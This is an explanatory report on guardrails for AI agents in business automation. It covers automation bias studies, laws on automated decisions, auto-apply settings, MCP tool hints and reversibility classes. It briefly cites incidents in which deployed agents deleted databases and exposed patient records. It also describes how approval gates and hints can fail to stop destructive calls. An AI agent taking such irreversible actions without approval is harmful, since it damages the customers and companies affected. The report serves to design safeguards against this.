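# Guardrails for AI recommendations and reversible actions in business automation platforms

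## What AI agents do inside business automation platforms

A business automation platform is software that runs a company's workflows across its systems, such as those for customer records, orders, support tickets, invoices and cloud infrastructure. In *Business Orchestration and Automation Technologies Reviews and Ratings*, the market research firm Gartner defines the current products as consolidated platforms that coordinate business processes, connect a company's applications, let staff build software with little code, and run AI agents. These platforms combine several older kinds of tool, including robotic process automation, in which a script repeats a clerk's clicks and keystrokes, and integration services, which pass data between applications.

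Older automation tools apply fixed rules, such as "if an invoice matches its purchase order, pay it", until someone changes them. An agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out steps by calling software tools. The person who sets it up supplies a goal, instructions and a list of tools, and the model decides which tools to use, in what order and with what values. This suits work that no script covers well, such as answering complaints, where every letter is different, but nobody has reviewed the particular step in advance. Companies therefore use permissions, approvals, automatic checks and ways to undo actions as guardrails to limit the damage from a wrong step.

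### How an agent works in a platform

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop in *Trustworthy agents in practice*. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. Anthropic lists four components of an agent: the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment (where the agent runs and the systems it can reach). A company that buys its model from a developer still controls much of the other three.

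Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* describes how an agent's loop starts in Copilot Studio, the company's product for building agents. The loop starts when a new row appears in a table, someone creates a file, or a set amount of time passes. A trigger then sends the agent a message, called the payload, with the details of the event and any instructions the agent's author attached. The model reads the payload along with its standing instructions and can choose only from actions the author defined beforehand. To take an action, it makes a tool call, which is a request to another program, such as "update this record", with the fields filled in. The platform runs the call and returns the result to the model, which makes another call or stops. Microsoft advises authors to keep a sequence under 15 actions because agents can be unreliable on longer ones.

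When an agent calls a protected system, the system checks the permissions of the account the call runs under. Copilot Studio's event triggers have relied on the account of the person who built the agent, so the agent performs all its actions "as you", according to Microsoft's *Add event triggers*. If a sales manager builds the agent, it can reach whatever the manager's connected accounts can reach, and colleagues who use it may get data that their own accounts can't access. Microsoft has since announced triggers that run on the end user's credentials, with a public preview set for July 30, 2026, according to a notice on the site of the IT company itelio.

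An agent can do only what its tools allow. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) describes an agent with 21 tools connected to Dynamics 365 Finance and Operations, Microsoft's software for accounting and supply chains. Thirteen tools let the agent use the program's forms as a clerk would, by opening tabs, filling in values and clicking buttons. Two let it find and run custom actions on the server. The other six handled data directly, and they included find, create, update and delete. The model could delete a record with a single request, just as it could find one.

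### A late-delivery complaint

Suppose a customer emails a retailer that her order is nine days late and asks what the company will do. Her email opens a support ticket, which triggers an agent.

The agent first reads the order by sending a find request. The platform queries the system of record, the database that the company treats as authoritative for orders, and returns the promised date, the carrier's last scan and the customer's history without changing the order.

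The agent then recommends a remedy, such as refunding the shipping fee and sending a replacement parcel. A recommendation proposes an action and leaves a person or a later step to carry it out, so the clerk can see the proposal on screen, but nothing has been refunded or shipped yet. The agent also drafts a reply to the customer, which the platform stores in the ticket. The clerk reads the draft, edits it if needed, and sends it.

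The last two actions change company data. The agent asks to change the order status from "in transit" to "replacement due", and the platform updates the database. If the warehouse runs its own workflow on that field, a second parcel may be on the packing table within minutes. The agent also finds two customer records with the same name and address, assumes one is a duplicate and requests its deletion, and the platform deletes it. If the records belong to a mother and daughter who share a name, the retailer has lost a real customer's record.

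| Action | What the model produces | Who or what executes it | Stage of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order | A find request | The platform | Gathering information |
| Recommend a remedy | A proposal in text | A clerk, if the clerk agrees | Selecting a decision |
| Draft the reply | The text of a message | The platform saves it; a clerk sends it | Selecting a decision, until someone sends it |
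| Change the order status | An update request | The platform | Carrying out |
| Delete the duplicate record | A delete request | The platform | Carrying out |

The model produces text, some of it in the form of requests. The platform executes those requests, so the model never accesses the database directly. Before a request is executed, a company can intervene with a permission check, a written rule or an approval gate, which stops execution until a person agrees.

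### Four stages of automation

The stages in the table's last column come from research on how people work with machines that long predates language models. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. Each can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A retailer can therefore leave acquiring information entirely to software while its staff implement the actions.

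The paper also points out that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. A clerk who once looked up the order and thought of a remedy now reviews an AI agent's proposal. This new job has its own weaknesses, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

None of the five actions in the complaint belongs to the second stage alone. This stage, analysis, happens between the visible steps, when the model compares the promised date with the last scan or judges that two records describe one person. An error in the analysis doesn't show up in the database until a later action relies on it. The draft reply belongs to the third stage while a clerk sends it, but moves to the fourth if the company lets the platform send replies by itself.

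How far an agent may go through these stages depends on its design as well as its ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be set independently of capability, since even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. One sample agent in Microsoft's documentation looks for duplicate account names in new database rows, much as the retailer's agent did, but its instructions tell it to create a to-do task for a person to investigate. The analysis is the same as in the complaint example, and a mistake in it takes up a few minutes of somebody's attention.

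The tools that developers install have nonetheless been shifting towards the fourth stage. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which agents reach outside software, into those that read data, those that reason about it and those that change something in the outside world. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the last group's share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%. Downloads count installations, not how often agents call the tools, and Stein cautions that they may mostly show what developers are trying out. Office and administrative work accounted for only 1.1% of downloads, so the trend is chiefly in software development.

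The four stages describe who does the work. They group the status change with the deletion, although a clerk can correct the status change in seconds and may have no way to undo the deletion. Guardrails need a second scale, reversibility, to separate the two.

### How often agents take risky actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports what share of agents' actions are risky or irreversible and how often a person is involved. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made in late 2025 and early 2026 through its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Because Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into sessions, it examined each call individually, together with the instructions and conversation that preceded it.

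Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk, where 1 means no consequences if something goes wrong and 10 means the action could cause substantial harm. It also scored each call for autonomy, from following explicit human instructions to operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk, deploying fixes to live web applications 3.6, and sending meeting reminders automatically 1.7. The reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy, so more autonomous actions were not necessarily riskier.

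Agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, made 80% of the calls. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible; Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence, may also bring harder tasks.

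Business administration makes up a modest part of this sample, while software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. The software company Cosmic, in a blog post on the study, puts back-office automation at 9.1%, sales and customer management at 4.3%, and finance and accounting at 4.0%. Business tasks make up a much larger share of use in an agent made for general office work. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* covers 1.2 million sessions from May 2026, and "business process and operations" was the largest category. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* gives its share as 33.4%. The article adds that the category probably includes finance and human resources, since the classification had no separate heading for either. The two studies count different things in different products, so they do not show growth from 9% to 33%.

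Anthropic did not break down the headline shares by field. This gap matters to anyone who runs a business platform, because mistakes in software are unusually easy to catch before they do harm. As Anthropic notes, people can test and review code before they release it. A customer-service agent that sends mail has no such stage unless someone builds one. Since 0.8% of all calls are irreversible and 9.1% are in the back office, the irreversible share of back-office calls could be anywhere from zero to about 9%.

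### Why a small share can carry most of the loss

The 0.8% of calls that are irreversible can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, 8 of them irreversible, and errs equally often on both kinds. Those 8 calls account for more than half of the expected loss if an error in one of them costs more than 124 times as much as an average error in the other 992. If a wrong order status takes a clerk five minutes to correct, 124 times as much is a little over ten hours of work. An email that discloses one customer's details to another can easily cost a company more than that. Many of the other 992 calls only read data, which lowers the average cost of their errors further.

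Even rare irreversible actions add up over a working day. If they were spread evenly across calls, a run of twenty calls would include at least one about 15% of the time. In practice they are surely frequent in agents that write to customers and almost absent from agents that compile reports, a difference that an average hides. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that a single error among the rare high-risk actions can have significant consequences. Stein cites incidents in which agents in live use deleted databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and he attributes them to the agents having tools for irreversible actions.

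### What the ratings can and cannot establish

All these shares are based on Claude's judgements of calls made by Claude models. Anthropic gave Claude no rigid criteria for each risk level and considers the scores more useful for comparing actions than as absolute measurements. Its researchers validated the labels against internal data where they could, but privacy rules prevented them from reading customer traffic.

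In manual checks, Claude was nearly always correct when it found no person involved, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none, for instance because a transcript contained a user's message that the agent was only moderating. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on the human involvement that was visible in the API traffic. The traffic can also understate oversight, since a customer may have reviewers or safeguards downstream that never appear in it. Claude also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest groups of calls were security tests. The sampling gives more weight to agents that make more calls, so a coding agent that edits files three hundred times counts a hundred times as much as a refund agent that finishes in three calls.

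Stein also used a Claude model to label tools, but he had 14 human experts check 100 tools each, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts. That can usually be judged from the tool's description, whereas whether an action can be reversed is harder to judge because it often depends on facts outside the call. For example, a request to delete a record looks the same whether or not last night's backup ran.

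## When a recommendation is safe to delegate, and when it becomes the decision

In the late-delivery complaint, the agent's recommendation looked like the safest thing it did apart from reading the order, because nothing happened until the clerk agreed. Rejecting a bad proposal takes the clerk a minute, and nobody needs a backup because the system of record hasn't changed. A recommendation can do harm by itself only through its contents, for example if it quotes data that the clerk's account can't open.

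This argument depends on the clerk's refusal as a safeguard, so she must be able to tell a good remedy from a bad one, have time to do so, and be free to say no. If she can't see the carrier's scans, has forty tickets waiting, and must write a justification only when she rejects a proposal, the agent is in practice deciding the refunds.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the main reason to doubt that the clerk's ability to refuse advice works as a safeguard. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that audit software, draws on research with people to distinguish two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, such as a proposal to issue a refund the company doesn't owe, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag, such as an outdated delivery address. Being able to refuse advice doesn't prevent errors of omission,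 because the machine gave no advice about the problem.

Much of the evidence predates language models. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if a machine took over a later stage of the work, or more of the work within a stage. For each experiment, the researchers used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, to measure how closely people's performance tracked the degree of automation. They then averaged the results.

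With more automation, routine performance improved (average tau 0.51), but people performed worse when the automation broke down and they had to do the task by hand (−0.34). They also had a weaker grasp of what was going on in the system, known as situation awareness (−0.29). These harms seemed most likely to appear when automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action, the step from the second to the third of the four stages of automation.

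Recommending an action is riskier than supporting the analysis behind it. If the retailer's screen shows "nine days late, last scanned at the regional depot, refunds allowed after seven days", the agent has supported the clerk's analysis, and she still has to think of a remedy. If the screen shows "refund the fee and send a replacement", the agent has selected the action. A company that wants the most cautious form of help can therefore have the agent stop at the analysis, though it gives up some of the benefit in routine cases.

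A later experiment supports this. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), participants did a simulated air traffic control task with either a little or a lot of automated help in detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, the participants who had less help resolved it faster.

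Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the 2014 meta-analysis's selection criteria reasonable, but they doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in emergent and essentially unpredictable ways. The meta-analysis also measured recovery after a complete breakdown, which is easier to notice than a plausible but wrong recommendation.

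### People advised by language models

Newer experiments directly test how people respond to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

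The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Since only half of the cases contained errors, scores on those cases probably fell by more than the average suggests. The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it measures the effect of wrong advice compared with right advice. Still, the participants had the training to judge the advice and were free to ignore it.

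Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. However, a clerk using a fairly reliable agent would also see a run of good advice followed by an occasional error.

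Some errors are invisible to a person who reviews one case at a time. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 participants up to four hiring tasks each. Participants had four minutes per task to read a job description, five résumés and an AI's recommendations, and to choose three candidates to interview. The researchers simulated the AI to control its racial bias. The candidates were equally qualified, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI favoured one group, they did too, up to 90% of the time. Under some conditions, the bias influenced even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

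Because the candidates were equally qualified, accepting any single recommendation was not a mistake. The harm appears only in the pattern across many decisions, which someone approving a single shortlist never sees. Everyone had four minutes, so the experiment can't show whether more time would have helped.

The effort needed to reject a recommendation also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions marked as AI-generated. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Many approval screens also make correction harder, since accepting a recommendation takes one click and anything else requires filling in a form.

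Not every study finds that people defer to the machine. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which physicians saw patients with or without preparatory help from a chatbot. The researchers found no systematic difference in the physicians' notes on history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test orders or treatment plans, and they take this as evidence that physicians did not simply adopt what the model had written. But these physicians gathered their own evidence from the patient in front of them, which a clerk working from a ticket often can't do.

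*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while incorrect advice made people less accurate than they were without help. Whether advice helps overall therefore depends on how often it is wrong. If correct advice raises accuracy by *g* points, wrong advice lowers it by *h* points, and a share *e* of the advice is wrong, the average change is (1 − *e*)*g* − *eh*. Advice helps on average when *e* is below *g*/(*g* + *h*). With a gain of 10 points and a loss of 30, less than a quarter of the advice can be wrong.

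The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious, but they seldom are. The experiments included far more errors than a company would tolerate in a product, so they show how vulnerable people are to wrong advice rather than how much a company should expect to lose.

### When the law treats advice as the decision

European data protection law has had to settle whether a system that only makes recommendations can count as making the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, highlights the phrase "a decision based solely on automated processing" in Article 22. A company might read this to mean that the article no longer applies once an employee signs off on the result.

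The EU Court of Justice's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* on December 7, 2023 made that reading much harder to defend. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and passes the scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that its scoring was not decision-making because any harm to an applicant came from the lender's independent decision. The court rejected this argument, the National Law Review reports. It held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract.

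According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the court relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The court also reasoned that applicants would otherwise lose protections that come with Article 22, including the right to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, says the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract. The law firm Michalsons notes that the court left it to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring.

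The ruling is about a score that one company sends to another, and a refund of a shipping fee is probably too minor to fall under Article 22. But the same reasoning could plausibly apply to an agent that recommends refusing credit or rejecting job applicants, if staff almost always follow its advice. The test is what people do with the advice, so a company can't pass it merely by calling the output a recommendation. If staff accept 99% of an agent's proposed refusals, the company will struggle to show that they make the decisions.

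Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and credit. The article specifically mentions systems that provide recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output.

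These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Even then, awareness alone may not achieve much. Wrong advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had spent 20 hours learning about language models.

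### How a setting turns advice into action

A company can change one setting to have software carry out the same recommendations it previously only displayed. IBM Turbonomic, for example, monitors a company's applications and the machines they run on. It recommends changes such as moving a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) to another host or reducing its memory. IBM's *Reference*, part of the product's developer documentation, defines a mode for each level of delegation. In disabled mode, Turbonomic does not display the action. *Leverage ServiceNow Change Management* (Awasthi and Siddareddi, 2022) describes the other three modes. In recommended mode, someone has to carry out the change outside Turbonomic. In manual mode, a user can have Turbonomic do it from the same screen. In automatic mode, Turbonomic makes the recommendation and executes it.

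Google Ads, where businesses buy advertising from Google, has a similar switch. An advertiser who turns on auto-apply chooses types of recommendation, and Google then regularly applies new recommendations of those types. Google's *About applying recommendations automatically* lists the available types, including adding keywords, removing redundant ones, changing the bidding strategy and showing ads to wider audiences. The last column of the table below shows what happens when nobody responds to a recommendation.

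| Product and setting | Who carries out the change | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Turbonomic, recommended | A person, outside Turbonomic | Nothing changes |
| Turbonomic, manual | Turbonomic, after a user accepts | Nothing changes |
| Turbonomic, automatic | Turbonomic | The change goes ahead |
| Google Ads, auto-apply off | Google, after the advertiser applies the recommendation | Nothing changes |
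| Google Ads, auto-apply on | Google | The change goes ahead |

The argument that recommendations are the safest class holds only when nothing changes if the user doesn't respond. With auto-apply on, advertisers can still review the day's queue of recommendations and dismiss any they dislike, but the platform applies the rest, even if they were too busy to look. One person's choice of settings replaces a long series of separate decisions.

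An advertiser who turns on automatically applied recommendations may not know exactly what they are agreeing to. Jenks explains in *Making it easier to manage automatically applied recommendations* that Google's ready-made "Grow your business" bundle can switch keywords to broad match, which lets ads appear for a wider range of searches, and hand bidding to automated strategies. Google says its recommendations may change over time and advises advertisers to check the page regularly. In January 2026, for instance, it withdrew the automatic creation of new responsive search ads. Advertisers also have reason to check because Google earns its money from the advertising it gives advice about.

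Auto-applied recommendations never increase an advertiser's budget, which limits the financial damage, although an account that had been spending less than its budget could still spend more. According to Google's *Manage auto-apply recommendations*, advertisers can switch off each type of recommendation at any time, see how often Google applied it in the past week, and find out which user opted in. Google emails weekly summaries only to those who turn on notifications.

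IBM Community's *Enabling and implementing Turbo on Turbo actions* (2024), a guide to automating Turbonomic's management of its own components, recommends starting in manual mode, checking that actions execute successfully, and then switching to automatic. This order is sensible, but it tests only whether an action runs without error, so a virtual machine could pass the check by moving to another host even when leaving it in place would have been better.

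### Guardrails for advice, and the evidence for them

The most common guardrail, showing evidence beside the recommendation, has a mixed record. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but that they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* finds no consistent benefit from explanations and notes that they sometimes increase trust in incorrect advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased model answers removed much of the benefit that physicians got from AI help, and additional reasoning from the model did not restore it.

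This favours evidence the reader can check quickly over a well-written argument. In the complaint example, a link to the carrier's last scan and the relevant line of the refund policy would let the clerk check the proposal in seconds. A paragraph from the agent on why a refund is fair would give her another claim to take on trust.

Showing people how reliable the advice is can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, derived from the average of three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4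 to 13.9). The physicians saw the benchmark score and the case-level ratings together, so the result doesn't show which one worked. The traffic light could also mislead people if all three models made the same mistake.

There is less evidence for offering alternatives. The blood-disease study gave physicians lists of possible diagnoses from a language model. The lists helped less-experienced physicians perform better but did not help specialists, and the improvement may have come from the suggestions rather than from having several to choose from. There is better evidence for a related method, in which people decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied on AI less when they had to do this. The clerk would pick a remedy first and then compare it with the agent's. This adds time to every ticket, so it suits decisions where a mistake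 has serious consequences.

Reviewers also need a practical way to carry out alternatives. In *Modify Turbonomic recommendations / actions before I approve them* (IBM Ideas Portal, 2022), a customer described negotiating a smaller resource reduction with an application's owner and asked to be able to edit the recommendation before Turbonomic executed it. IBM marked the request "not under consideration". Reviewers who can only accept or reject a recommendation have a reason to accept one that is roughly right.

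Letting people abstain seems to be a weak safeguard on its own. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were asked six hard questions about visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 6%. Access to the AI also made people less accurate and more confident. Without money at stake, people with access were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it, and their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6.

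In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it would on a clerk's screen. Participants declined to answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI. When they earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they declined 7% of the time, compared with 39% for people with the same incentive and no AI. Answering film trivia with an AI that is nearly always wrong is very different from office work, and the researchers point out that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the advice is usually right. A company could set up its agent to give no recommendation when the records conflict, so that the clerk has no answer to rely on, but the experiments didn't test an AI that abstains and can't show how well that would work.

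The override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject or change, is easy to track. Turbonomic, for example, already labels actions as accepted or rejected in manual mode. But the rate is hard to interpret. Suppose clerks reject 20 of 1,000 recommendations. If exactly those 20 were wrong, the review worked perfectly. If 100 were wrong and the clerks caught only 20, 80 mistakes went through. The override rate is 2% in both cases. Approval rates for permission prompts are ambiguous in the same way.

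A company can tell the two situations apart only by finding out how many recommendations were wrong. It can plant some known errors, as the researchers did in the physician trials, and block them from taking effect. It can also ask a second person to decide a sample of cases without seeing the advice. None of the experiments described here tested whether monitoring override rates makes people more careful, so monitoring is better justified as a way to detect a failing review than to improve one.

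Outcome checks measure whether the advice turned out well. The film experiments indirectly support holding people to results. Paying for accuracy raised the share of correct answers among people with AI advice from 10% to 17% in one experiment, from 11% to 16% in another, and from 7% to 14% in a third. Where participants had to request the advice, payment also reduced how often they did. Even when paid, they remained less accurate than people who had no AI.

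A company can only check outcomes if it keeps a record of why each change happened. In IBM Ideas Portal's *Need a way to see details of executed actions* (2025), a user who had fully automated virtual machine placement reported that the measurements behind a recommendation were visible before execution but missing afterwards, so the user couldn't explain to a customer why Turbonomic had moved the customer's virtual machine. Outcome checks also don't cover advice that people rejected, since nobody learns how it would have worked out. And because the checks come after the action, they can improve later recommendations but can't restore anything the action destroyed.

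## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

A non-destructive action isn't always reversible. An email to a customer deletes and overwrites nothing, but the sender can't take it back once she has read it. Deleting her record is destructive, but an agent with a tested backup and permission to restore from it can undo the deletion.

An action is destructive if it deletes, overwrites or disables something. It is reversible if the party that took it can restore the prior state before anyone outside has seen or relied on the change. Handling the late-delivery complaint could involve actions that are only destructive, only reversible, both or neither.

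| | Reversible | Not reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive | Delete a duplicate record that the agent can restore from a tested backup | Delete the only copy of a record |
| Non-destructive | Save a draft reply in the ticket | Email the reply to the customer |

Some actions in the right-hand column are less serious than others. A compensable action leaves a trace, but a further step can make up for it at a limited, known cost, as when a company cancels an order for a fee. An irreversible action, such as disclosing one customer's details to another, has effects that nobody can take back or make up for. A company that requires approval only for deletions would let an agent make that disclosure without approval.

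### The Model Context Protocol's four hints

The Model Context Protocol, the standard behind the tools that Stein sorted, lets a server, the program that offers tools to an agent, attach four true-or-false hints to each tool about what it does. The client, the application that runs the agent, can read the hints before calling the tool. These hints matter because many products use the protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits. A blog post by the protocol's maintainers explains each hint and what a client might do with it.

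| Hint | Question it answers | Assumption if the hint is missing | What a client can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation if the answer is yes |
| `destructiveHint` | If the tool changes something, does it destroy rather than add? | Yes | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same values? | No | Retry after a failure |
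| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside people or systems? | Yes | Check the output for untrusted content |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. A client that follows them assumes an unlabelled tool may destroy data, reach outsiders and do further damage if called again.

None of the hints indicates whether anyone can undo the action. `destructiveHint` distinguishes destructive changes from additions. Sending an email adds a message, so a server can truthfully label its email tool non-destructive. `openWorldHint` would be true for that tool, but also for a web search. `idempotentHint` indicates whether repeating a call has any further effect. Deleting a record twice has the same result as deleting it once, so a delete tool can be idempotent even if the deletion is permanent.

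The maintainers call the labels hints because nothing in the protocol guarantees that they're accurate. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. When the labels were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the protocol requires clients to treat the hints as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

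Unlike a hint, a contract enforces a decision. If a company needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, the maintainers advise it to use network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) instead of a hint. Hints are more useful to a company that runs its own servers, because it can check the labels and base rules on them. According to the maintainers, most clients don't make this distinction and treat the user's decision to install a server as proof of trust.

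Many non-malicious servers leave the hints out. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the labels of 98,291 tools on remote servers in the protocol's official registry. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one hint, but a single publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share drops to 52.8%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found lower coverage, as 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in its sample had no hints. Of the 194 servers in that sample that offered tools, 72 labelled all of them and 122 labelled none.

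`destructiveHint` is also less informative than its frequency suggests. Trofimov and Novikov found it on 65.8% of tools, but most of those tools were also labelled read-only, where the hint has no meaning. It had meaning for only 12.9% of tools, and servers declared 3.1% to be destructive.

### What clients do with the hints

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how 41 open-source applications and developer kits handle an ordinary tool call under default settings, and found that a destructive hint changed nothing in 39 of them. Seven of the 39 ask the user before ordinary calls regardless of the hint, although VS Code, a code editor, doesn't ask about tools labelled read-only. The other 32, including the workflow platforms n8n and Dify, have no approval step. Of the remaining two, Codex CLI, a coding agent, uses the hints to decide whether to ask, and Qwen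 Code leaves the decision to a language model. Companies can change these defaults.

Applications could close most of this gap by following the protocol's cautious assumptions. Yao and colleagues paired 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications in their sample and found that in 60.7% of pairs, the application would run the tool without enforced human approval. If every application asked for approval unless the hints marked a tool as read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools whose hints wrongly mark them as safe.

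However, users would see many more prompts. For tools that the researchers' automatic filter flagged as risky but that turned out not to be destructive, users would be asked in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. The filter also missed many destructive tools. With those included, at least 10.6% of pairs across all 41 applications and kits would still run without approval.

Yao and colleagues use "destructive" more broadly than the protocol does, to include tools that send messages or move money. Two human annotators confidently classified 56 of the sampled tools and disagreed with the language models' labels on five. The models had labeled all five destructive, but the annotators thought their actions, such as renaming a project, were reversible or harmless. A single yes-or-no label is a poor measure of both data loss and difficulty of recovery.

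### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, preprint, November 2026) proposes labeling calls by how recoverable their effects are. Its Reversibility Classes run from R0, for calls that change nothing, to R4, for calls with irreversible effects. A call's class describes what follows if the call succeeds as requested. The class also depends on who is acting, because it takes into account only the permissions and recovery tools that the acting account already has.

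R1 is the class for actions that the agent can undo exactly. An action qualifies only if it meets three conditions:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the call, contains the full prior state.
2. The acting account can write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can meet the first condition and fail the other two. Suppose an agent changes an order from "in transit" to "cancelled" by mistake. The log still shows the old status, but if the platform locks cancelled orders, the agent needs an administrator to reopen this one. And if the customer has seen the cancellation and bought the item elsewhere, correcting the status doesn't bring back the sale.

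| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example from the preprint's registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone | Run a read-only database query |
| R1, restorable | The acting account restores the exact prior state, which no outsider has observed | Act, then notify | Commit a change in Git, a version-control program |
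| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget | Create a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort; includes changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask every time | Close a browser |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible; includes disclosure | Never act alone | Run a query that writes to a database |

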